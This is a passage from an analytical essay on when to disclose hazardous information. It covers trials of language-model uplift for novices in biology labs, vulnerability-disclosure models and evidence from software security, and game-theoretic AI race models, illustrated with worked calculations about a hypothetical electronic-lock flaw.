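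Most of the argument depends on that last claim, which outsiders cannot easily check because proper evidence would be hazardous to publish. Jia and colleagues also mention the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter a yearly competition in engineering biological systems. These students have teachers and laboratories, so their success does not show what an isolated misuser could do. But classifying tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn is an improvement, because it lets a holder ask which skill a misuser would lack and whether he could acquire it in a month.

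### A laboratory trial with language models

Language models could weaken the barrier by answering a beginner's questions as they come up, and on written tests they already seemed able to do this. According to an account of the trial described below, published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But these novices worked at computers and did not have to make anything.

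Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or showed them how to use the equipment. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

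The researchers had said in advance that they would judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five without them (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. On individual tasks, people with models tended to do slightly better. People did best at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. People with models also got at least as far as the others at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

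Because so few people finished, the team afterwards pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of some benefit is about 86 per cent.

The trial could easily have missed a substantial effect, so it is a mistake to read this as "no effect". The main comparison rests on nine successes, and its interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

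The trial does not support a claim of large effects either. Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, reports "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* How reassuring that is depends on what counts as "large". In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results beforehand. They expected success rates of 27 per cent with language models and 12 per cent without, a ratio of 2.25. The trial's result was a surprise mainly because participants did so badly both with and without the models. The predicted ratio is still inside the interval, though near its upper end.

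A modest ratio can also matter if many people try. For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If 66 of a thousand such novices would have succeeded with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with language models (interval about 45 to 155). Success at these tasks would not mean they could make a weapon, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project. But a determined misuser could study at home and ask others for help, which the participants could not do.

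The trial does weaken the common assumption that tacit knowledge is hard to gain without a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves in eight weeks. This fits the view of Jia and colleagues that beginners can pick up basic manual skills quickly. However, few participants completed the whole sequence, so basic skills were not enough for most of them.

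### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A later analysis suggests that some participants failed because the models misled them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examines the conversations and notebooks from the trial. It concentrates on a task in which people had to choose the right DNA components before assembling them, a choice that requires no manual skill.

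In the original records, 56 people in the language model group were counted as choosing correctly because the right components were among those they had requested. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, which made the manual work look very hard. But many had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues count only 29 people who used the right components and a suitable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

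The 41 per cent may be too high for everyone else, since people who made the right choice may also have been better with their hands. It also comes only from the group with language models, so it doesn't measure how much the models helped. Still, it changes what the trial implies about future models. Better models would help little if missing manual skill caused most of the failures, but they should help more if wrong advice caused many of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

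Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. The closest recent study is about planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports work by researchers at Amazon and a consultancy. Participants with a little relevant education wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a language model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without a model and revised it with one the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans in every domain contained instructions of expert quality, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit from the model only in the radiological domain.

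This design separates help with starting a plan from help with improving one, which are easy to confuse. But it is open to the same objection as the Nth Country Experiment, that nobody had to carry out the plan.

AI developers also publish their own assessments. In its 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the models as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but judges that they do not cross its threshold for novel ones. It says the judgement about novel weapons is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it is uncertain. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's later assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already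 treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds.

This does not contradict Hong and colleagues. The models are about a year newer, and a developer may reasonably add safeguards because it cannot rule out harm. That decision requires much less evidence than demonstrating harm in a trial, so it does not give modellers a number for novices in a laboratory. A modeller who needs one still has to start from the interval of 0.74 to 2.62, then allow for newer models probably being better than those in the trial.

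### Questions to ask about a finding

A holder can turn all this into a short set of questions about a particular finding:

- Which misusers could already do this, or would soon find out how?
- What would the others still lack if they read everything the holder plans to release?
- Is the missing piece something they could buy, something they could look up, or a skill? If it is a skill, would it take weeks to learn or years?
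- Could somebody else turn the release into a tool, and how soon?
- Could a language model supply the missing piece to someone who does not know enough to notice a wrong answer?

For the lock, perhaps ten people could already do it, most of the rest could not build a device, and a hobbyist could sell them one within the year. The group would then plan for 850 new intruders, even though its paper alone would add 150.

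People often skip these questions and think of only one type of misuser. Some think of the most capable, and argue that publishing a flaw does no harm because professional thieves will find it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe met this argument in the debate over AI systems that generate text, where the claim was that state propagandists could build their own, and they warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors". Others think of the least capable, who could not follow the paper if they read it. In the lock example, publication adds no intruders from either group, so someone who considers only one of them would conclude that it adds none at all, when it adds 150 people who belong to neither.

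Uplift studies can encourage the second error. Hong and colleagues tested beginners, and Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high expertise. Their results are weak evidence about a trained biologist who lacks one technique. Such a person may gain more from a good answer than a beginner would, because he can tell when an answer is wrong.

The group with the lock flaw could test its guess about the middle zone by showing the draft paper to people about as skilled as a typical burglar. If 3 out of 20 opened the lock, the best estimate would be 150 in a thousand, with a 95 per cent interval from about 30 to 380. But the test would also tell 20 more people the secret, and at the earlier reproduction number of 0.8, about 100 people would know on average as a result. It would be safer to test people on a harmless problem of similar difficulty, as Hong and colleagues did with tasks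 that stood in for the dangerous ones.

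## Weighing what misusers gain against what defenders gain

A paper that lets 150 more people open a lock does harm only until the maker repairs the lock, and the paper may prompt that repair. Researchers in law, political science and AI policy have modelled this trade-off. They largely agree on which facts matter but disagree on what those facts usually are.

### Why soldiers keep secrets and programmers publish

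Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains how both can be right. He asks how much a disclosure tells attackers that they would otherwise have missed. He also asks how much it improves the defence, either by teaching defenders how to fix a weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Each answer can be low or high, which gives four cases:

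| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

An army that published the positions of its landmines would help the enemy and learn little in return. The lock flaw is a case of information sharing, because burglars and the maker would both gain a lot from hearing about it. The matrix doesn't determine whether to disclose in such cases. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post about a draft of the paper, calls the model semi-mathematical because it ranks effects as high or low without numbers.

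Secrecy works best when attackers learn little from each attempt. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but anyone who survives or watches will avoid it next time and can tell others where it is. The owner can restore the surprise by digging new pits between attacks. A hidden camera stays secret longer because a trespasser can pass it many times without noticing it. Programmers face more attempts than soldiers do, since hackers can easily probe a mass-market program repeatedly. Hiding the program's design therefore protects it poorly, though its users still need to keep their passwords secret.

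By this test, the electronic lock is more like a program than a minefield, because a burglar can buy one, practise on it at home, and use what he learns on every door with the same model. The number of attempts an attacker can easily make matters more than whether the target is a physical object or software.

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without attackers also hearing, and when nobody has the authority to make them act. For example, telling a lock maker privately is enough if it can send a repair to every door over the internet, but if thousands of building owners each have to order a new part, somebody will have to tell them, and burglars will hear too.

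Whoever decides whether to disclose may also have the wrong incentives. Swire expects government agencies and companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. His follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats competition as a motive separate from security. A lock maker that fears losing sales may hide a flaw even when its customers would be safer knowing about it.

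### When both sides are searching

The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, consider when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They distinguish three kinds:

- Organizational information describes how terrorists operate. The American military holds more than a million captured documents, and researchers have used declassified ones to identify weaknesses common to covert groups. Terrorists could use the same documents to correct those weaknesses.
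- General information can reveal weaknesses that nobody has noticed. In 2003 a doctoral student mapped the American fibre-optic network from public sources and found its choke points.
- Target-specific information describes a weakness that the government already knows about, such as poor defences at a nuclear power plant.

They offer no formal model for organizational information. They would release it whenever society can make better use of it than terrorists can. They expect this to be the usual case, because the people who study terrorists far outnumber the terrorists' own analysts.

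In the model for general information, the government and the terrorists race to find weaknesses, the government to repair them and the terrorists to attack them. The more information the government releases, the faster both sides find weaknesses. A longer search may lead the terrorists to a better target, but it costs them money and gives the government time to repair whatever they might have found. At some point the terrorists stop searching and attack the best target they have found so far.

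The result depends on which side searches more efficiently. If the government is much faster, a long search is not worthwhile for the terrorists, so they attack early and hit valuable targets less often. If the terrorists are much faster, any release makes matters worse. Between these extremes, the better the government is at using the information, the more it gains from a release.

Public performance data helped defenders in the case of the American border fingerprint system. Two researchers used data from a government website to show that people on a watch list could evade the system by making their prints harder to read. They also found a remedy, scanning more fingers from anyone with poor prints, and the programme began to adopt a version of it. The programme's managers had not thought of this weakness, so they would not have known which experts to consult in private.

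Shapiro and Siegel think it highly unlikely that terrorists would search better than society, but they support this with general reasoning and selected cases, not measurements. They also assume that terrorists don't get better at finding valuable targets with practice. This assumption fits a small group in hiding better than one with a safe haven and its own researchers. Shapiro and Siegel advise officials to check which kind of group they face.

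For target-specific information the search is over, and a release has two opposing effects. It makes terrorists more likely to know about the target, and it usually makes an attack less likely to succeed. Let k be the chance that they know and s the chance that an attack would succeed. For a single target, leaving aside any political backlash, a release helps if

k₁s₁ < k₀s₀

where 0 marks the values before the release and 1 the values after it. Suppose the release raises k from 20 to 80 per cent. It then has to cut s to less than a quarter of its former value. If k was already 80 per cent and rises to 100, a cut of just over a fifth is enough. What terrorists already know therefore matters a great deal, and Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging it by how easily a passer-by could notice the weakness. Anyone could see that trains carried dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol. It would take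 substantial research to discover that an airport detector missed something.

When there are several targets, releasing information that protects one can send attackers to another, perhaps one that the government values more. Telling only the people responsible for a target avoids some of these problems, but they may not want to pay for its protection. When the American nuclear regulator revised its security rules after the attacks of September 2001, it left out some weapons that intelligence analysts considered a threat, because the industry thought the defences would cost too much. Power companies began to take spare transformers seriously only after many articles publicised the danger. Publicity can make reluctant owners act, though these examples don't show how often it does.

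### What defenders need before publication helps them

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same comparison to scientific findings. On the attackers' side, factors such as independent discovery and absorption capacity produced the figure of 150 for the lock. On the defenders' side they ask:

- Would defenders have found the information, or noticed the danger, without the publication?
- How many more people would work on a solution because of it?
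- Does a good solution exist, or is the weakness built into the fundamentals of the system?
- Can defenders detect an attack, and is detection enough to stop or deter it?
- Can one organisation impose the solution, or do many people have to adopt it, perhaps at their own expense?

A bad answer to one of these questions can cancel good answers to the rest. Publicizing a master-key flaw might attract many capable locksmiths, but it will not protect buildings whose owners refuse to give up master keys. If defenders already know the only obvious way to misuse a technology, warning them adds nothing, even where a good solution exists.

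### Three options for the lock

The group that found the lock flaw can compare its options using some more invented figures. If each person who can open the lock breaks in once every ten years on average, the 10 intruders who could find the flaw themselves will together make one attack a year until the lock is repaired. The 150 who could use it only if told will together make 15 attacks a year once the flaw is public.

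If the group publishes now, public pressure leads the maker to repair the lock within six months. All 160 people can use the flaw for half a year, which at 16 attacks a year gives 16 × 0.5 = 8 attacks.

If the group gives private notice, telling only the maker, the repair takes a year because nobody is pressing for it. The ten make one attack in that time. The others do nothing unless the flaw surfaces before the repair, in which case they can use it for whatever remains of the year. The average length of that exposure is

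E = T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r

where T is the time the repair takes and r is the yearly rate at which the flaw surfaces, which the earlier estimate of the secret's life put at 0.5. The term after the minus sign is the average time during which the secret is still safe before the repair. With T at one year, E is 0.21 years, or about eleven weeks. The 150 then make 15 × 0.21 = 3.2 attacks, for a total of 4.2.

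If the group stays silent, the flaw becomes public after two years on average, and the maker repairs it six months later. The ten make two attacks while the flaw is secret, and all 160 make eight more in the six months before the repair.

| Option | Attacks by the 10 | Attacks by the 150 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, repair in six months | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Private notice, repair in a year | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
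| Silence until the flaw surfaces, repair six months later | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

Private notice has the best outcome even though the repair takes twice as long, because there is a 61 per cent chance that the flaw stays secret for the whole year. Silence has the worst outcome because, under the model's assumptions, the flaw will surface eventually. Waiting only postpones the eight attacks that publication would cause, and the ten continue in the meantime.

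### What would reverse the ranking

Private notice can lose to publication in this model only if publication brings the repair sooner. If the maker would take six months in either case, private notice gives 1.4 attacks and publication still gives 8.0. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Publish now | Private notice | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
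| Maker takes six months after private notice | 8.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| Maker takes two years after private notice | 8.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Flaw surfaces at a rate of 1.3 a year | 8.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Flaw surfaces at a rate of 4.1 a year | 8.0 | 12.4 | 8.2 |
| Finished tool raises the 150 to 850 | 43.0 | 19.1 | 45.0 |

The last row has far more attacks but the same ranking, so the maker's speed again matters more than the number of burglars. When repair times are short, exposure grows roughly with the square of the delay T, so halving the delay cuts exposure to slightly more than a quarter.

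Publication becomes the better choice when the maker would need more than about 18 months after private notice to fix the flaw. That threshold assumes the maker keeps to its slow timetable even if the flaw becomes public in the meantime. If the maker instead hurried and finished within six months of the news, the total for private notice would fall from 4.2 to 3.3, and the threshold would rise to nearly three and a half years. So before publishing because a maker is slow, the group should ask whether the maker would stay slow in an emergency.

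In the earlier calculation, the rate rose to 1.3 a year if AI tripled the speed of independent discovery. That rate nearly removes the advantage of private notice, and the ranking reverses at about 1.4. If discovery were ten times as fast, the rate would be 4.1 a year, and a private warning followed by a year's wait would be the worst of the three options. The group should then press for a faster repair before it considers publishing, because private notice with a six-month repair would still lead to only 4.8 attacks.

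If the flaw can't be repaired, publishing it early only makes the harm start sooner. The 150 attackers start two years earlier on average and together make about 30 more attacks. Owners might respond by hiring guards or fitting a second lock, but publication would otherwise raise the number of attacks from one a year to 16. Early publication would reduce attacks only if those precautions prevented more than 15 in every 16.

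These figures depend on several simplifications:

- As in the formula for expected harm, misusers all learn of the flaw at the same moment and the repair reaches every door at once.
- Every independent discovery again counts as the end of the secret, even if the finder tells only the maker.
- Telling the maker does not increase the risk of a leak. If 50 employees learned of the flaw and were as discreet as the group's own confidants, r would rise to 0.6 and private notice would give 4.7 attacks.
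- A burglar who cannot open this lock goes home, when he might break into the building next door.

The totals also leave out any value people place on knowing the truth. *Do Citizens Want the Truth about Terrorist Threats Regardless of the Consequences?* reports two surveys in which respondents clearly preferred full disclosure of some information about terrorism, especially threats to airlines, whatever the consequences for the industry or future threats.

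### Does finding software flaws reduce attacks?

Software is the best place to test such models because people have recorded thousands of disclosures. In 2004 the security consultant Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether the whole effort did any good. Let p be the chance that somebody else will rediscover a flaw, C_priv the cost of attacks by the few who exploit it quietly, and C_pub the cost of attacks after everyone knows. In the case most favourable to disclosure, every rediscoverer is an attacker. Disclosure then reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

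p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If quiet attacks would do a tenth as much harm as public ones, p has to exceed 91 per cent. If the two would do equal harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. For the lock, with two attacks during the silence and eight afterwards, it is 80 per cent. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the lock flaw has a 99 per cent chance of surfacing within ten years, which is well above that threshold.

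Rescorla doubted that most software flaws would pass this test. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, they should find fewer in a given program as it ages. He looked for such a decline in a public database and found only weak signs of one. The most optimistic reading of the data was that half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years, and the least optimistic was that the stock was effectively endless. If the stock was endless, attackers would almost never find the same flaw as a researcher, so publishing it would give them a new one.

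He pointed out that delay has value even if every flaw surfaces eventually, because people prefer harm later to harm now. Economists account for this preference by discounting future costs, commonly by 3 to 12 per cent a year. At 12 per cent, silence and publication lead to almost the same discounted number of attacks on the lock, about 7.8 each. Discounting burglaries this way is debatable. A better reason to value delay is that owners may replace the locks before the flaw surfaces.

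Rescorla's argument assumes that people find flaws in random order. On a security mailing list, one reader objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very often ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the rate of rediscovery was an open question.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, examined how often different people find the same flaw. Microsoft credited outside finders with 182 flaws in its security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. By writing to the finders and reading their reports, Ozment confirmed that at least two people had independently reported each of 14 of these flaws (7.7 per cent) before Microsoft released a fix. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited every finder.

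That disproves the idea that rediscovery is negligible, but 7.7 per cent is far below 50 or 91. The comparison depends on how much time is allowed for rediscovery. Ozment says repairs usually took less than three months. If three months were the average and the rate stayed constant, someone else would find 27 per cent of flaws within a year and 80 per cent within five years. The rate probably falls over time. These data, like the later studies of rediscovery, also leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet.

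Ozment also traced flaws in one version of the OpenBSD operating system to the dates when programmers had introduced them, which avoided some errors in Rescorla's database. Two statistical models fitted the results and suggested that the number of remaining flaws was falling. Ozment and a colleague later analysed more data and found that the decline started later and was slower. Finding and repairing flaws probably makes some programs safer, but these data do not show that the gain outweighs the harm from publicising them.

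### Attacks after the repair

Rescorla's model also differs from the lock calculation in that most attacks happen after the repair is released, because many users are slow to install it. He assumes that a researcher tells the maker about the flaw and that the news comes out with the repair. A repair can also reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the new version with the old, and he mentions rumours that attackers were already doing this.

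Suppose owners take six months on average to install the lock repair, with the share of unrepaired doors falling exponentially. If the 150 learned of the flaw from the repair and could use it at once, they would make another 7.5 attacks. They would make 4.5 if they needed three months to work out how to use it, and 7.2 if they needed a week. AI systems that analyse code could shorten that interval, and the benefit of private notice would then depend more on how fast owners install the repair. Rescorla recommended automatic updates for this reason. He noted that makers of closed software might hide a repair in a routine update, but he was unsure whether they could stop attackers from working out what had changed.

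### Deadlines and publicity

The calculation for the lock assumes that publicity makes a company act faster. Ozment describes a 2004 study in which Arora and colleagues tested this by comparing flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first reported privately. Immediate publication made companies more likely to repair a flaw, and to do so sooner. It also increased attacks, so society may have been worse off overall.

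A middle course is to tell the company privately and publish after a deadline. The American coordination centre CERT/CC, which mediates between finders and companies, allowed 45 days and could extend this for difficult repairs. In a second paper, Arora and colleagues modelled such a coordinator and found that neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy was best for society. In the model, companies without a deadline took too long because faster repairs cost them more. The coordinator therefore did best to set a deadline earlier than the company would have liked. Ozment objects that the model does not properly weigh the harm of early disclosure against the risk of rediscovery.

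In the lock example, setting a deadline can lead to fewer attacks than publishing immediately. Suppose the maker would take two years if left alone, so that private notice without a deadline leads to more attacks than publication. The group instead gives the maker six months and promises to publish after that. If the maker meets the deadline, the total is 1.4 attacks. If it ignores the deadline and starts work only when the group publishes, the total is 9.4. Immediate publication gives 8.0, so the deadline is the better choice if the maker has more than a 17 per cent chance of meeting it. The maker has to believe that the group will publish, however, because if the group keeps extending the deadline, the fix will again take two years.

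Ozment summarises a model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan in which the best deadline for disclosing a flaw depends on the cost of the repair, the danger of the flaw and the kind of users affected. When a flaw affects several companies, no policy in their model can guarantee that all of them will repair it.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on software flaws that became known through full disclosure with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger when researchers reported many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers may take advantage of overworked security staff.

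Full disclosure may have done more damage even though the total number of attempts did not change, because early attacks hit more unrepaired systems. The unchanged total is still evidence against the fear that publicity always multiplies attacks. In the lock model, publication raises the total from 4.2 to 8.0 because the 150 would otherwise probably not learn of the flaw before the repair. If software attackers learn of most flaws soon after a limited disclosure, full disclosure would mainly change the timing of attacks. Finders may also choose full disclosure for different kinds of flaw, which would make the two groups hard to compare.

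### Where the lessons from software fail

Several conditions favour publishing flaws in software. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and that the fix removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less. People used to these conditions may also publish out of habit in fields where those conditions do not hold.

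Biological threats often have no quick remedy. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus would help defenders if it led to a treatment in reasonable time, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. There was still no vaccine for HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. People could therefore remain vulnerable for years after a paper was published, even if every scientist who read it wanted to help. As with a lock that nobody can repair, disclosure could then help misusers more than defenders.

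Defenders may also have little use for the information that attackers need. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Defenders benefit from knowing the size of a nuclear explosion and the danger of fallout, and a government can share both facts without explaining how to enrich uranium.

The weaknesses that people exploit with AI are often social. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that is useful nearly all the time and that no software update can remove. Researchers who published text generators sometimes proposed just warning the public that what it read might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information too. Such warnings also do little for people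 who have no good way to tell what is fake.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples in 2020 and did not count attacks or repairs, so their conclusion is a reason to examine each case but does not estimate how many papers are harmful.

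Publishing a model could shift the balance towards defenders if it helped them detect the model's output automatically. Researchers at the University of Washington had this in mind when they built Grover, which generates fake news articles, and published the code for building it. But when they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Using a detector for imitated voices might also mean monitoring private calls and sometimes flagging genuine ones. Attackers can train their systems against any detector they obtain, so Shevlane and Dafoe see a case for not making one freely available.

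## Predicting how rivals react to what is disclosed

The attack totals in the lock case include only harm from people who misuse what they learn. True information can also do harm without being misused, by changing what competitors expect of one another. Suppose two companies are developing a replacement lock, and each plans to test its design for a year. One then announces, truthfully, that it will start selling in six months. The announcement doesn't help burglars, but the other company skips half its tests to keep up, and thousands of buildings end up with a lock that jams during a fire.

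To predict this kind of harm, the company with the news has to work out how the news will change its rival's plans. That depends on what the rival already believes, how much it would mind losing, and whether cutting corners would help it win.

### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race with the development of very powerful artificial intelligence in mind. Each team has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the best performance wins and uses its technology. The probability that this causes a disaster that hurts everyone is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

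A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, η, measures how much a team loses if a rival wins safely instead. When η is 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and when η is 1, it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that η is 0.9 and that two teams know exactly how far apart their capabilities are. If the leader wins, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.1 times the leader's safety level. If the laggard wins, its expected payoff is its own safety level. It will therefore cut its precautions to a tenth of the leader's but no further, because winning with fewer precautions would be worse for it than losing. The leader has to stay ahead of a laggard that does this. A leader with safety s gives up s in performance while the laggard gives up only 0.1s, so the leader can afford the difference,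 0.9s, only if it is no larger than the gap in capability. This gives

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and gap/0.9

With a known gap of 0.09, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. The chance falls to 50 per cent with a gap of 0.45 and to zero with a gap of 0.9 or more. The more capable team wins in every case, but in a close race it has to abandon nearly all its precautions to do so. If enmity (η) were lower, at 0.45, a gap of 0.45 would be enough for complete safety.

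Teams behave differently if each knows only its own capability. A weak team can win only if its rival is weaker still, so it skimps to improve its poor odds. A strong team expects to win anyway and would bear the cost of its own carelessness. In a race between two teams, Armstrong and colleagues find that each team's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, the chance of disaster for some particular pairs is:

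| Capabilities of the two teams | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.4 | 26% | 100% |
| 1.4 and 0.4 | 26% | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 79% | 100% |

Revealing capabilities greatly raises the risk of disaster if the teams turn out to be level and greatly lowers it if one is far ahead. A team that does not know its rival's capability has to average over the possibilities. If every rival capability from 0 to 1.44 is equally likely, a team at 1.4 faces a 26 per cent chance that the race ends in disaster when both sides stay silent and a 34 per cent chance when both reveal their capabilities. For a team at 0.4, mutual disclosure lowers that chance from 59 to 53 per cent.

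Averaged over all pairs, the result depends on how widely capabilities vary:

| Range of possible capabilities | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0 to 2.5 | 0 | 19% | 32% |

Keeping capabilities private is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak, while making them public is dangerous mainly when the two are close. As the range of capabilities widens, it becomes much less likely that both teams are weak but only somewhat less likely that they are close, so secrecy is safer than disclosure when capabilities vary widely. It is safest if teams don't know even their own capability, because a team that might be ahead or behind has little reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to AI researchers knowing what resources they have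 but not how hard the problem is.

More competitors make the race more dangerous both when nobody knows any team's capabilities and when everyone knows every team's. The 20 per cent in the table rises to 68 per cent with five teams instead of two. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few would have been serious contenders.

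### How luck changes the result

In this model the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. Two states compete, each with performance k = x − s, and the chance that state i beats state j is

P(i wins) = e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

The quantity m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model turns into the earlier one. Each state chooses its safety level to maximise

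sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × P(j wins)

The effect of luck is easiest to see with two states that know they are equally capable and have the same safety level, s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it. It also loses ε/2 from the cut, because it wins half the time and is then less safe. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/(ηm). With η at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 89 per cent when m is 20, 63 per cent when m is 6 and 26 per cent when m is 3. Once m falls to about 2.2, both states choose complete safety, because cutting safety hardly improves their chances of winning.

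Public information is riskier than private information only in decisive races, because its danger comes from revealing near ties, which quickly become safer as luck plays a larger part. With private information, the danger comes mostly from weak states, whose behaviour changes more slowly. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plot of average risk for η = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer than private when m is below about 6 and riskier above that.

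The switching point of 6 applies only to those two settings. With the same settings, as m grows without limit, the risks under public and private information become equal again, at the 49 per cent in the table above. So even in a highly decisive race, secrecy may help very little. Nobody can measure m directly in a real race, though Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain the scientists sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort could easily have been wasted. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and American spending rose steeply.

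In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that leading AI companies regularly published their results on capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to what the model without luck would predict. This is only weak evidence for their version, because it does not show how much the companies would have spent on safety if they had known less about one another.

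They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing an unfinished system. Each side then carries the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. When nobody knows any capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 20 per cent to 56 per cent if winner and loser contribute equally to safety. A leader that reveals its progress should therefore consider what its rival might rush to test, even if the rival has no chance of winning.

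### Missiles and Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of private information with the race to build intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories made missiles "like sausages". The United States built missiles rapidly and had more than a thousand by 1965. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' reading, the United States took a risky course because it wrongly thought it was behind, and might have avoided it if both sides' capabilities had been public.

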